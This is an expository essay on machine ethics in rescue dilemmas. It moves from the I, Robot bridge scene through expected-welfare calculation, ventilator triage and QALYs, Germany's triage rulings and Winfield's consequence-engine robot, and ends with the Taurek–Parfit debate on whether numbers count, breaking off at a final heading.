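# Choosing whom to save: utilitarian calculation and moral sensitivity in machine ethics

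## Rescue, triage and the charge of coldness

A rescue case is one in which an agent can save some endangered people but not all of them. Lifeguards, ambulance crews and hospital doctors face these cases. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of moral decisions by machines, ask how a machine should choose in such cases.

A familiar example comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004), set in a future full of working robots. A truck driver falls asleep on a bridge and his truck pushes two cars into the water. Del Spooner, a police detective, is in one of them, badly hurt, and a 12-year-old girl called Sarah is stuck in the other. Spooner shouts at a passing robot to save the girl, but it pulls him out instead because it has calculated that he is more likely to survive, and Sarah drowns.

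The two numbers people often remember from the scene, 45% for Spooner and 11% for Sarah, are correct. *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (Grau, 2010), a philosopher's essay on whether robots should be utilitarians, gives both, as do The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions* and the film database IMDb. Grau describes them as the chance that each person could be saved, while IMDb describes them as each person's chance of survival. The difference would matter to a rescuer, because if Spooner had a 45% chance of surviving without help, that would be a reason to swim to Sarah, who needed help more. The story makes the most sense on Grau's wording, where the numbers are the chances that a rescue attempt would succeed and whoever the robot leaves behind will almost certainly drown.

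Spooner's rescue differs from the better-known trolley problem, in which someone must either stand by while a runaway trolley kills five people or divert it onto a track where it kills one. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) open *Innocence over utilitarianism* with this rescue, then turn to their own experiments on robot lifeguards. They chose a rescue dilemma partly because both options are actions, so nobody can object that the robot intervened when it could have stood by.

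The robot also doesn't use one person to save another. Grau describes a doctor who kills one healthy, lonely patient and shares out the organs to save five others, which looks like a clear violation of the patient's rights. Sarah's death doesn't help Spooner, who would have been just as safe if her car had never left the bridge. If the robot's choice is cold, it must be for some reason other than killing.

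### The case for the robot

The robots in the film obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. This law does not determine whom to rescue, because someone comes to harm whichever car the robot swims to. The second law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, so it is little help when the first law requires saving both people. The robot needs another way to rank them, and in the film it uses their odds of survival.

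Utilitarianism offers a reason to let them. It is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as the classic utilitarians. They took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain.

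A robot at the waterside cannot know who will live, so it cannot choose the act with the best actual result. It can choose by expected welfare instead, multiplying the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, defines subjective consequentialism as the view that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences. If each survival counts as one and nothing else counts, going to Spooner has an expected value of 0.45 lives and going to Sarah has 0.11. Finer measures of welfare, such as years of healthy life, can change those numbers.

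Grau finds it easy to see why utilitarianism appeals to the programmers and engineers who would have to build an ethical machine, because it turns right and wrong into numerical calculation. He also grants that it can look like common sense made explicit. If one of two acts reduces suffering more, it is hard to see why anyone would choose the other.

The robot's impartiality is also attractive. It saves Spooner, but not because he is a policeman or because he is the one shouting, which he does on someone else's behalf. A machine that follows a rule can also explain its decision, as the film's robot could in one sentence. An article in Scientific American on designing ethical robots argues that they should be able to apply ethical principles to unanticipated situations and cite those principles when asked to justify their actions.

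### Triage

Doctors were making such choices long before anyone proposed that machines make them. Triage means sorting patients by priority when care is too scarce or too slow to reach everyone in time. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, laid the groundwork for the modern practice by treating the wounded according to the gravity and urgency of their injuries, regardless of rank or nationality. In the First World War, French and Belgian doctors divided casualties into those likely to live regardless of treatment, those likely to die regardless, and those whom immediate care might save. The categories that military doctors used in Korea (immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant) still underlie most systems. "Expectant" patients are those whom the staff expect to die. Some modern systems are algorithms in the ordinary sense, since they use a fixed series of checks to assign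 each patient to a category.

Doctors do not generally think triage is heartless. Armies, hospitals and ambulance services teach it and hold drills in it. This is understandable, because a medic who could not bear to rank the wounded would still be choosing by treating whoever lay nearest, and more of the wounded would probably die.

The Daily Beast describes a small experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in which a roboticist programmed a robot to push stand-ins for humans out of danger. The robot succeeded when one was at risk, but when two were, it failed to decide 42 percent of the time and let both "die". The robot was very simple, and its failure doesn't support utilitarianism in particular, but it does suggest that a rescuer isn't kinder just because it has no way of ranking people.

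TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, compares the robot to rescue workers and field medics, who often make the choice that Spooner hates it for. The comparison is fair up to a point, but triage differs from utilitarianism. Larrey's principle sorts patients by injury and urgency and excludes some considerations, such as whose life would be happiest or who has the most friends to grieve. The variant that comes closest to counting every consequence, and is much harder to watch than ordinary triage, is one form of "reverse triage", in which army doctors treat the least injured first so that those soldiers can return to fighting and help win the battle.

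Triage staff also work with worse information than the robot seems to have, since nobody in a real emergency has survival odds as exact as its 45% and 11%. A 2014 review found that emergency rooms in the United States underestimated the severity of a patient's condition 34% of the time. Planners have typically accepted overestimates in up to half of cases to avoid such misses, which reflects a judgement that underestimating is the worse mistake.

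Staff can still give palliative care to the patients at the bottom of the list, even if they cannot save them, and this can be the difference between a painful death and a fairly peaceful one. So triage shows that ranking people need not be cold, but the robot's way of ranking them may have been cold.

### Sensitivity to the case

Spooner thinks a human being would have known better. The most promising way to make sense of this is a sensitivity-based view, on which choosing well means perceiving and responding to the particulars of a case, which no fixed formula ranks in advance. "Sensitivity-based" is a convenient label for a family of differing views, and no school of philosophers goes by that name.

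Someone who holds the sensitivity-based view would consider, among other things, that Sarah is a child, that she is alone because the driver of her car is already dead, and that Spooner is begging the robot to go to her even though he stands to lose if it does. The odds also matter, and they might have settled the matter if Sarah's chance had been one in ten thousand. But on this view, nobody could have written down beforehand how much each of these considerations weighs against the others.

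Moral sensitivity is different from following one's feelings. A rescuer who swims to the nearest car because he has panicked, or who picks the child who looks like his own daughter, feels strongly but has noticed very little. On a sensitivity-based view, a rescuer who does either is mistaken, and another person could point out what he missed. Iris Murdoch and other philosophers of moral perception treat seeing a situation accurately as a moral achievement in its own right, and one that takes effort. Compassion, which is concern for a particular person's suffering, has a place in this view because it can both motivate a rescuer and help him notice what matters.

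Moral sensitivity can also mislead. Spooner believes a child died because he was saved, and his certainty about what any human would have done comes partly from guilt. The Daily Beast reasonably questions whether humans would have chosen differently. And if no formula ranks the considerations in advance, nobody can predict what a morally sensitive rescuer will do, which is a problem for anyone who has to build the machine or certify it as safe.

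### Three charges of coldness

People who call the robot's choice cold may mean that it reached the wrong verdict, that it chose for the wrong reasons, or that it responded wrongly to the person it did not save. Spooner treats these charges as one, but they need separate answers.

Grau notes that a utilitarian could agree that the robot reached the wrong verdict and should have tried to save Sarah instead of Spooner. Sarah had more years ahead of her, was probably capable of more joy than the grumpy Spooner, and may have had more people to mourn her. If her survival was worth a little over four times as much as his, trying to save her was the better choice despite her lower chance of survival. On this reading, the robot miscalculated, and the remedy is a more accurate calculation. Grau thinks the reading is a stretch, though not ridiculous, and probably not what Spooner has in mind.

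Spooner says "11% is more than enough". Taken literally, this means that a rescuer ought to try whenever the chance of success is above some threshold. But 45% is also above that threshold, so Spooner needs a further rule, that a child goes first, to choose between the two. Together the rules give the verdict he wants, but they are also a formula that a machine could follow without compassion.

Even if the robot was right to save Spooner, it can still be accused of acting for the wrong reasons, and Grau thinks this is closer to Spooner's real complaint. Spooner is offended that the robot calculated at all, as though it were blind to something any decent person would see. A robot named Sonny raises a purer form of this objection in the film. VIKI, the central computer, decides to take control of humanity to save it from itself, and asks Sonny whether he sees the logic of her plan. He accepts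 her calculation but finds the plan "too... heartless".

Grau connects the complaint to the philosopher Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many". Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife only after reflecting that morality permits it in situations of this kind. His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife. The example does not fit the robot neatly, because Spooner and Sarah are both strangers to it. Grau also argues that objections of this type lose much of their force against machines. Demanding strict impartiality from people is wrong partly because it cuts them off from the commitments that make their lives their own. A robot need not have such commitments, since its designers can leave them out.

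That reply addresses the harm that calculating does to the one who calculates. It is a weaker answer to a critic who thinks the robot failed to see Sarah properly, because her loss, if it was one, is the same whatever sort of self the robot has. Grau distinguishes objections about the agent from objections about the people the agent affects, and holds that no redesign of the robot's character can remove the second kind. His example is the violation of rights, as in the case of the organ-harvesting doctor. It is much less clear whether Sarah has an equally serious complaint, since nobody violated her rights by saving someone else.

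The charge of a wrong response is about what happens after the choice. Spooner knows Sarah's name, dreams about the accident and wears her necklace for the rest of the film. The robot has nothing more to do with her once it turns to the other car. Someone who makes this charge may agree that the robot should have saved Spooner, and even that it should have decided by the odds, but still think Sarah was owed something more, perhaps regret or an explanation to her family from whoever sent the robot out. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is still owed, or appropriate to feel, after the best available choice.

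A defender of the robot can therefore concede one criticism and reject another. One defender might concede that the robot undervalued Sarah's remaining years, and so reached the wrong verdict, but insist that weighing expected welfare was the right way to think. Another might defend the verdict and admit that the robot's reasons would be chilling in a human lifeguard, but add, with Grau, that a machine is not a human lifeguard. A third might compare the robot to a good triage doctor, who ranks patients by their odds without apology and afterwards sits with those she could not save, and conclude that the robot did only the first half of the job.

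Critics can divide in the same way. A rescuer of great sensitivity might have looked at both cars, seen that Sarah was almost out of reach, and gone to Spooner. She would have made the same choice as the robot for different reasons, and a critic who objected only to the robot's reasons would have no objection to her.

The charge that the robot reasoned badly is connected to the charge that it chose wrongly. The robot took no account of Spooner's plea. If its reasoning leaves out a man's wish to give up his own chance to a child, the same fault may lead it to a wrong choice in another rescue. A person judging one rescue can set the robot's reasons aside and look at who survived. That is harder with a machine that will make thousands of such choices, most of them in situations its designers never imagined.

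If a calculation can include a child's age and a compassionate rescuer can consider the odds, what distinguishes calculation from compassion? And which of the three charges could a welfare-maximising machine answer: that it reaches the wrong verdict, that it acts for the wrong reasons, or that it responds wrongly to those who lose out?

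## Calculating which choice maximises expected welfare

To choose by expected welfare, an agent lists the available actions and estimates how much each one raises each endangered person's chance of survival. It assigns a value to each person's survival, multiplies that value by the gain in probability, and adds up the results for each action. It then chooses the action with the highest total, using some other method to break ties.

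### The formula

The gain in expected welfare from an action is

G(a) = Σᵢ [pᵢ(a) − pᵢ(0)] × vᵢ

Here a is an action, such as swimming to Sarah's car, and i stands for each person in danger in turn. The probability that person i survives is pᵢ(a) if the rescuer does a and pᵢ(0) if the rescuer does nothing. The value of person i's survival is vᵢ. The sign Σᵢ means adding up the results for everyone in danger, and G(a) is the total.

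Strictly, expected welfare is a sum over possible outcomes, not people. Ten people in danger can live or die in 1,024 different combinations, and a rescuer who applied the definition directly would need the probability and welfare of each one. The formula needs only ten terms because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when people's fates are linked, as when two of them are in the same car. But the formula works only if the value of one person's survival doesn't depend on who else survives, and it often does. A small child's life will probably go worse if her parents die, and a rescuer who wants to count this has to consider each combination of survivors in that family.

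For the two cars in *I, Robot*, we can assume that Spooner has 45 years left to live and Sarah has 70, although the film doesn't give these figures. If whoever the robot leaves behind will drown, pᵢ(0) is zero for both of them. Going to Spooner is then worth 0.45 × 45, or about 20.3 life-years, and going to Sarah is worth 0.11 × 70, or 7.7. Counting years instead of lives narrows the gap from about four to one to under three to one, but going to Spooner still has the higher expected value.

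The calculation would favour Sarah only if the numbers were quite different. Her chance of survival would have to be about 29%, or Spooner would have to have only 17 years left. If his 45 years and both probabilities stay the same, Sarah would need 184 years ahead of her. Grau's suggestion that a better calculation might favour Sarah therefore depends on the other factors he mentions, such as how much joy she would have had or how many people would mourn her, which are much harder to estimate during a river rescue than her age.

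Misunderstanding the probabilities would matter more than any of this. Suppose that 45% and 11% were the chances of surviving without help, as IMDb's wording suggests, and that a rescue always worked. The robot would then add 0.55 to Spooner's chance and 0.89 to Sarah's, an expected gain of about 24.8 life-years for him and 62.3 for her, so it should have swum to Sarah. The formula subtracts pᵢ(0) so that a rescuer does not mistake a person's chance of survival for the difference a rescue would make. The subtraction never changes the ranking of the actions, because it takes the same amount off each total.

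The formula also ranks only the actions the designer has listed. If those are saving Spooner and saving Sarah, the robot will choose the better of the two. It will not consider breaking Spooner's window, leaving him to swim and going on to Sarah, even if that is possible and might be better than both.

### One ventilator, three patients

The formula does not specify what vᵢ measures, and deciding that is a moral choice. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it. The ventilator would raise patient A's chance of survival by 0.30, B's by 0.60 and C's by 0.50. If they survived, A would live for 50 years and B for 10, both in full health. C would live for 40 years with a long-term condition that scores 0.5 for health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than being dead. Multiplying years of life by this score gives quality-adjusted life-years,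 or QALYs.

| Patient | Gain in chance of survival | Years left | Health score | Expected lives | Expected life-years | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 50 | 1 | 0.30 | 15 | **15** |
| B | 0.60 | 10 | 1 | **0.60** | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.50 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **20** | 10 |

B gets the ventilator if the hospital counts lives, C if it counts life-years, and A if it counts QALYs. Three doctors who agree on the medical facts could therefore each choose a different patient.

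Counting lives fits the view that B, with ten years left, still stands to lose everything he has. But it treats ten more years as equal to fifty, and few people would say the same of ten more days. Counting life-years avoids this problem by treating saving a life as prolonging it, which is all it ever is. But older patients will then lose to younger ones whenever their chances are similar, and B may feel that he paid into the hospital for longer than either of the others.

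Health economists developed QALYs mainly to compare treatments, not to choose whom to save. A health service with one budget needs a common unit to compare a hip replacement, which relieves pain without lengthening life, with a cancer drug that lengthens life without making it more comfortable. The scores for health conditions usually come from surveys. In one method, the time trade-off, a researcher asks people how many years in full health they would find as good as ten years with a given condition. An answer of five gives the condition a score of 0.5.

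If C's score is 0.5, saving C is worth 10 QALYs and saving A is worth 15, but at any score above 0.75, C would come first. Whether C gets the ventilator may therefore depend on how a sample of people, most of whom have never had the condition, answered a question about trading away years of life.

A programmer who picks the simplest measure, setting vᵢ to 1 for everybody, is still making a moral choice. In this example, that choice saves 14 fewer expected life-years. The loss may be justified, but somebody has to decide whether it is.

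### What hospitals planned to count in 2020

Planners faced this choice in the spring of 2020, when hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) made saving the most lives the main aim, and considered extra years of life mostly when choosing between patients with similar chances of survival. They advised against using QALYs, partly because there would be no time to collect the information in an emergency and partly because using them would raise ethical and legal problems. They also wanted to give front-line health workers priority because these workers could go back to saving others, which is a utilitarian reason that does not depend on the workers' own welfare.

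*A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) proposed a points system for a triage officer to apply. A patient could get up to four points for failing organs and up to four more for other illnesses likely to shorten life, and patients with the fewest points had priority. The system therefore counted both lives and, more roughly, life-years. White and Lo opposed excluding whole categories of patient from the start. They used age only to break ties, favouring younger people because they had had less chance to live through life's stages.

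German doctors relied widely on recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine. The Federal Constitutional Court's order *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) describes them in detail. DIVI issued the first version on 25 March 2020 in consultation with seven other professional associations. The deciding factor was how likely a patient was to survive the acute illness with intensive care. Serious additional illnesses and frailty counted as signs that a patient's chances were poor.

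DIVI's factor corresponds to pᵢ(a) in the formula, a patient's chance of survival with treatment, not the amount by which treatment raises that chance. By this factor, a patient with a 90% chance on a ventilator and an 80% chance without one would rank ahead of a patient with a 60% chance on it and none without, even though the ventilator would raise the second patient's chance by six times as much. Ranking patients by their gain from treatment is sure to give the same order if everyone in the queue has the same chance without the ventilator, for instance because all of them would die.

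All of these schemes need an estimate of survival, and many American plans took theirs from SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. Clinical staff give a patient between 0 and 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Intensive care specialists devised it in the 1990s to describe how ill their patients were, not to decide who should get a ventilator.

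SOFA predicted deaths poorly in the pandemic. Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied 675 people who needed ventilators for COVID-19 pneumonia. When they compared patients who died with patients who lived, the one who died had the higher SOFA score in about 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Age alone was a better predictor, at about 66%.

This is a problem for anyone who hoped that survival odds would be a neutral basis for choosing. A hospital that ranked these patients by SOFA would have saved few more lives than one that chose at random, though its decisions would have looked precise. Using age could have improved its predictions, but older patients would then have lost out under a rule that was meant to be about survival, not age. A welfare maximiser has no objection to that in principle, because age is evidence like any other, but many of the people who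 wrote triage rules did object.

### The disability objection

The best-known objection to QALYs is that they put disabled people in double jeopardy, as the philosopher John Harris argued in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). A disabled person has already had one misfortune, and QALYs add another, because the disability lowers the score for every year the person would live and so lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. Harris thought that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so, however long or healthy the rest of their lives would be. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, made a similar case against QALYs in 2019.

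Survival scores can do the same thing less visibly. Part of SOFA measures how well a patient speaks, moves and opens their eyes, so someone who could not speak before they fell ill may get points for a failing nervous system even though it has not changed. Frailty scales have a related fault. As the Federal Constitutional Court pointed out, the scale DIVI referred to was meant for other purposes and took no account of disability, and many disabled people need help with daily life, which can make them look frail when they are not.

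Part of the complaint is that the numbers are wrong. Expert bodies told the court that medical professionals often misjudge the quality of life of disabled people, and several described unconscious stereotyping in medical decisions. A utilitarian can accept all of this. If C's life goes much better than 0.5 suggests, the score is mistaken and the hospital should correct it.

The correction does not answer Harris's own objection. Even if C agrees that her condition makes each year half as good as it would otherwise be, Harris would still say that this is no reason to let her die and save A. A utilitarian who measures welfare in QALYs has to disagree.

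Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) defended QALYs in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* by imagining people who choose a rule for hospitals without knowing whether they will be disabled. They argued that self-interested people in that position would pick the rule that gave them the greatest expected amount of healthy life, even though it might count against them later. The argument is serious because it starts from each person's own interests and involves no contempt for disabled people. It shows that the rule is a good bet for someone who doesn't yet know whether they will be disabled, but C already knows and never agreed to the bet. Some people would also choose more cautiously if they might turn out to be C, and accept a smaller expected total for a better guarantee.

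Another reply is to change the measure. When a treatment extends life, some health economists count every added year as a full year, whatever the patient's health, and keep the quality scores for treatments that make people healthier. On this measure C's 40 years count in full, and C gets the ventilator ahead of A. But a treatment that saved C's life and also cured her condition would count for no more, over the years it added, than one that only saved her life, and C would surely think the cure was worth something.

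Dropping the quality scores also does not help people whose disabilities shorten their lives. Counting life-years still gives them lower priority, and the German court had to decide whether that was lawful.

### The German rulings

Nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, brought the case in 2020. They complained that parliament had left the choice of patients to medical associations and that, under DIVI's recommendations, doctors might treat their impairments as signs of a poor prospect. In its order of 16 December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the law didn't protect them. The German constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that the legislature has a duty to act where life is at stake and people can't protect themselves.

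According to the court, doctors may consider how likely a patient is to survive the acute illness, since this concerns whether the treatment will work and does not judge the value of the patient's life. They may not consider long-term survival, because people who have a shorter life expectancy due to a disability, or whom doctors merely assume to have one, would regularly be given the lowest priority. The court said the aim would then be to maximise human lifespans instead of the patient's survival.

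Doctors could still consider a patient's other illnesses, but only as far as they affected the chance of surviving the current one. DIVI had said much the same in July 2020, but a press release from April 2020 had mentioned illnesses that shorten life expectancy. The court thought the recommendations left too much room for confusion. It didn't object to scales as such, and acknowledged that they can speed up urgent decisions and help doctors treat patients alike.

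Suppose that A, B and C would all die without the ventilator, so that the gains in the table are also their chances of survival. The court's criterion puts B first, as the formula does when every vᵢ is 1, so a welfare maximiser can follow the criterion as long as someone else fixes the values. But the court's reasons are different. It repeated that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, and it allowed a criterion based on survival because it did not see this as weighing lives. A utilitarian will find this distinction hard to maintain, because preferring a 60% chance to a 50% chance is also a way of choosing between B and C, and C loses as much by it as she would by a ranking on life-years.

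The court left the choice of remedy to the legislature but suggested options including criteria written into law, decisions by more than one doctor, documentation and better training. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress (2025) describes the section's requirements in *Germany*, a bulletin from its law library. The section applied to shortages of intensive care caused at least partly by a communicable disease. It allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and explicitly ruled out disability, age and frailty as criteria. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

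The section also banned "ex-post triage", which means taking a ventilator or an intensive care bed from one patient to give it to another. Emanuel and colleagues had defended this practice in 2020. On expected welfare alone they seem to be right, because the formula ignores who came first. If B arrives an hour after C, the calculation is the same as if they had arrived together, apart from any harm the transfer itself does. Supporters of the ban think that withdrawing treatment that still benefits C is a different kind of act from declining to start it.

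Section 5c lasted less than three years. Fourteen doctors challenged it together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) by the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations. The court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025 (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, 2025) and published the order on 4 November.

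The court based its ruling on occupational freedom, which includes a doctor's freedom to choose how to treat a patient. Only a body with the power to do so may pass a law limiting that freedom, and the court found that the power to regulate triage lay with Germany's states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Library of Congress notes that, because the court had already found this fault, it did not decide whether the content of section 5c was constitutional. The court did not rule that doctors may now prioritise patients by age or life expectancy, and the 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands.

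That duty now falls mainly on the states. The Berlin Senate (2025), the city's government, told its parliament in November that it would work with the other states towards a uniform rule. Five months later the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still calling for one. It wanted to keep the ban on ex-post triage. It also went further than the court, saying that once doctors have found that several patients each have a real prospect of surviving, they must not compare those prospects, because such comparisons carry a particular risk of discrimination.

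For the three patients, this could mean that B's 60% no longer counts for more than A's 30%. The proposal removes the last number the formula could use, and the position paper doesn't name another way to choose a patient. A lottery would fit, and there are arguments for using one between people with equal claims. But over many such cases, a lottery among A, B and C would save about 47 people in a hundred, while choosing B would save 60. An opponent of the proposal could reasonably ask whether the 13 additional people who would die under the lottery were also owed some protection.

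### A robot that predicted consequences

Hospital staff can argue about a rule and then apply it with some judgement, but a robot must be able to carry out every step of the calculation. In the Bristol experiment that The Daily Beast described, Winfield, Blum and Liu built a small robot that carried out most of these steps.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) begins with an imaginary case in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. It runs each one through an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the researchers call a consequence engine. It then gives the result one danger value for itself and another for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

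| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The robot then chooses its action by a rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, bumping into the human to keep her out of the hole.

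The danger values combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, much as an expected value does, but the rule isn't an expected-welfare calculation because it never adds the two columns together. The robot's own safety counts only when none of its actions would make any difference to the human, so in principle it would drive into the hole to reduce the human's danger from 4 to 3. That is sensible enough for a cheap robot, but it would be alarming in a self-driving car, where the passengers' safety would depend on which column the programmer had put them in.

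The team ran the experiment with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, and the "hole" was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. One robot, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and could not detect the hole. The table of values from 0 to 10 was too simple for this experiment, so the researchers scored A's options with mathematical functions. One function drew A towards its destination, and a stronger one drew it towards H when the simulation showed H in danger. Every half second, A compared about 30 places it could move to, simulating the next ten seconds for each.

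When A had only itself to protect, it avoided the hole every time. When H was also heading for the hole, A always left its path and drove close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away. A then continued to its destination.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. Winfield and colleagues report that over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) says A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

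A clearly had time to save one robot, and the videos showed what went wrong. A would detect that one robot was in danger and start towards it, then detect the other and turn round, until it was too late to save either. Winfield calls this dithering and writes that the robot changes its mind. When a reader objected that it had no mind, he agreed that his language was too anthropomorphic, but pointed out that the robot does change its decision. The successes depended a good deal on luck, because no two runs began in exactly the same way and A sometimes happened to detect one robot's danger early enough to deal with it before detecting the other's.

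Robot A failed because it lacked a rule for committing itself to one of two equal claims, not because of its values. H and H2 mattered equally, and any sensible measure of welfare would have ranked rescuing H level with rescuing H2, and both well above rescuing neither. A could have broken the tie once, in any way, but it repeated the whole calculation every half second with no memory of its last choice, so the tie kept recurring while the other two robots moved.

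Winfield explains that the team thought hard about adding a rule but decided against it, partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule. One reader of his post replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot that finds two courses exactly equal picks one at random and sticks to it.

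## Deciding whether the larger number should be saved

Winfield's robot A couldn't choose between two stand-ins that mattered equally. If a third stand-in had been heading for the hole alongside H2, a welfare maximiser would have chosen to save that pair, because saving two is worth more than saving one. The formula gets this result by aggregation, adding up the claims or benefits of different people to decide between groups. Most people assume that a rescuer should save the larger group when everything else is equal. A few philosophers deny this, and their opponents have found it surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with their view.

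The usual example comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A doctor has a small supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Foot thought the doctor should treat the five. In a two-page reply, "Who is Wronged?" (1967), Elizabeth Anscombe asked which of the five could complain if the doctor gave the whole supply to the one. None of them had a right to it. Each could say that he needed the drug, but so could the man who got it. Anscombe accepted that "there are more of them" is a sensible reason for treating the five. She denied only that a doctor acts badly if he treats the one because that man needs it.

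### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) went further and argued that the numbers do not matter in themselves. He first supposes that the drug belongs to David, the patient who needs the whole dose. Taurek thinks David may take it, even though five strangers will die. He reasons that none of the five has a claim on David's drug, so the five together have no claim either.

Taurek next considers an owner of the drug who knows and likes David. He argues that if David may put his own life first, the owner may put David's life first too. Liking someone is a weak excuse for ignoring a real duty. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers would not be allowed to give it to a foreign civilian just because he preferred him. Taurek concludes that if liking David is enough to release the owner from saving the five, the owner never had a duty to save them, and that an owner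 who has never met any of the six has no such duty either.

The obvious objection is that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for. It is worse for each of the five if the five die, and worse for David if David dies. Taurek cannot make sense of an outcome being worse from nobody's point of view, in a way that David ought to accept. If the five die, each of them loses as much as David would have lost, but nobody loses five times as much. Similarly, he says, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He therefore compares David's loss with each other person's loss separately, and finds them equal.

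With no reason to prefer either side, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of being saved. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side and one on the other.

*Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of course notes, connects this to the nature of charity. A charitable person sees things from the point of view of whoever needs help, and so is moved by what would be bad for David or for one of the five, not by how much value the world would lose. Taurek says he can empathise with each of the six, and this compassion leads him to toss a coin. That is uncomfortable for anyone who expects compassion to correct cold calculation, because Taurek's compassionate rescuer would let fifty people die if the coin came up tails.

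Taurek does allow an exception that probably covers most machines anyone would build for rescue work. He imagines a volcanic island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south. The captain of the only coastguard ship tosses a coin and sails south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have failed in his duty, because the ship isn't his. The islanders have equal claims on it, and they could have agreed beforehand to save as many as possible, since none of them knew where they would be. If one of six people will be separated from the other five, and each is equally likely to be that person, saving the larger group gives everyone a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

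A public hospital or a coastguard's robot is in much the same position as the captain. But the agreement depends on people not knowing where they will be. Islanders who live in the south know that they will usually be in the smaller group, and Taurek thinks they could fairly demand an equal chance or a lower contribution. Like patient C with QALYs, they already know that the rule is likely to work against them. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) considers a case where the five ask David to help pay for a rescue service that would always save them first, and answers that the five should pay his share.

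### Parfit's reply

Parfit's main objection is to the step from what David may do to what other people may do. He thinks David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it allows each person to give priority to their own life, not to just anyone's. A stranger who saves David is not saving his own life, so this permission doesn't cover him. The case of the owner who likes David is harder. Parfit agrees with Taurek that a mild preference could not cancel a duty to five people, and he thinks most of us would conclude that the owner ought to save them. If the owner loved David, letting him die would be a terrible loss, and a loss that great might release the owner from a duty that still bound everyone else.

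A consequence of Taurek's own reasoning makes Parfit's reply more attractive. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything himself. Taurek thinks the arm's owner would be allowed to save his arm rather than the other person's life, so he has to allow the rescuer to do the same. It is much easier to believe, as Parfit does, that some permissions are agent-relative.

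Parfit's argument about the sum of suffering starts with a single life. Fifty headaches can be worse for one person than a single migraine, and Taurek gives no sign of finding this unintelligible. If fifty people each have one of these headaches, there is about as much suffering, although nobody feels all of it. Someone who insists that suffering can be summed only if one person feels all of it might as well insist that he must feel it all at one moment, in which case a long illness would involve no more suffering than its worst second.

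This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that it should decide whom to save. Taurek could agree that there is more pain when more people are in pain and still deny that this matters more. Parfit recognises this position and says he can think of no one else who holds it except C. S. Lewis. His remark suggests that the view is unusual, but it is a weak argument against it.

Parfit also thinks that saving the larger number treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek appeals to equality too, but he does so to defend flipping a coin, which gives each person an equal chance of being saved. A rescuer who can't save everyone has to choose between giving people equal chances and giving them equal weight, as Parfit wants.

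### Breaking a tie

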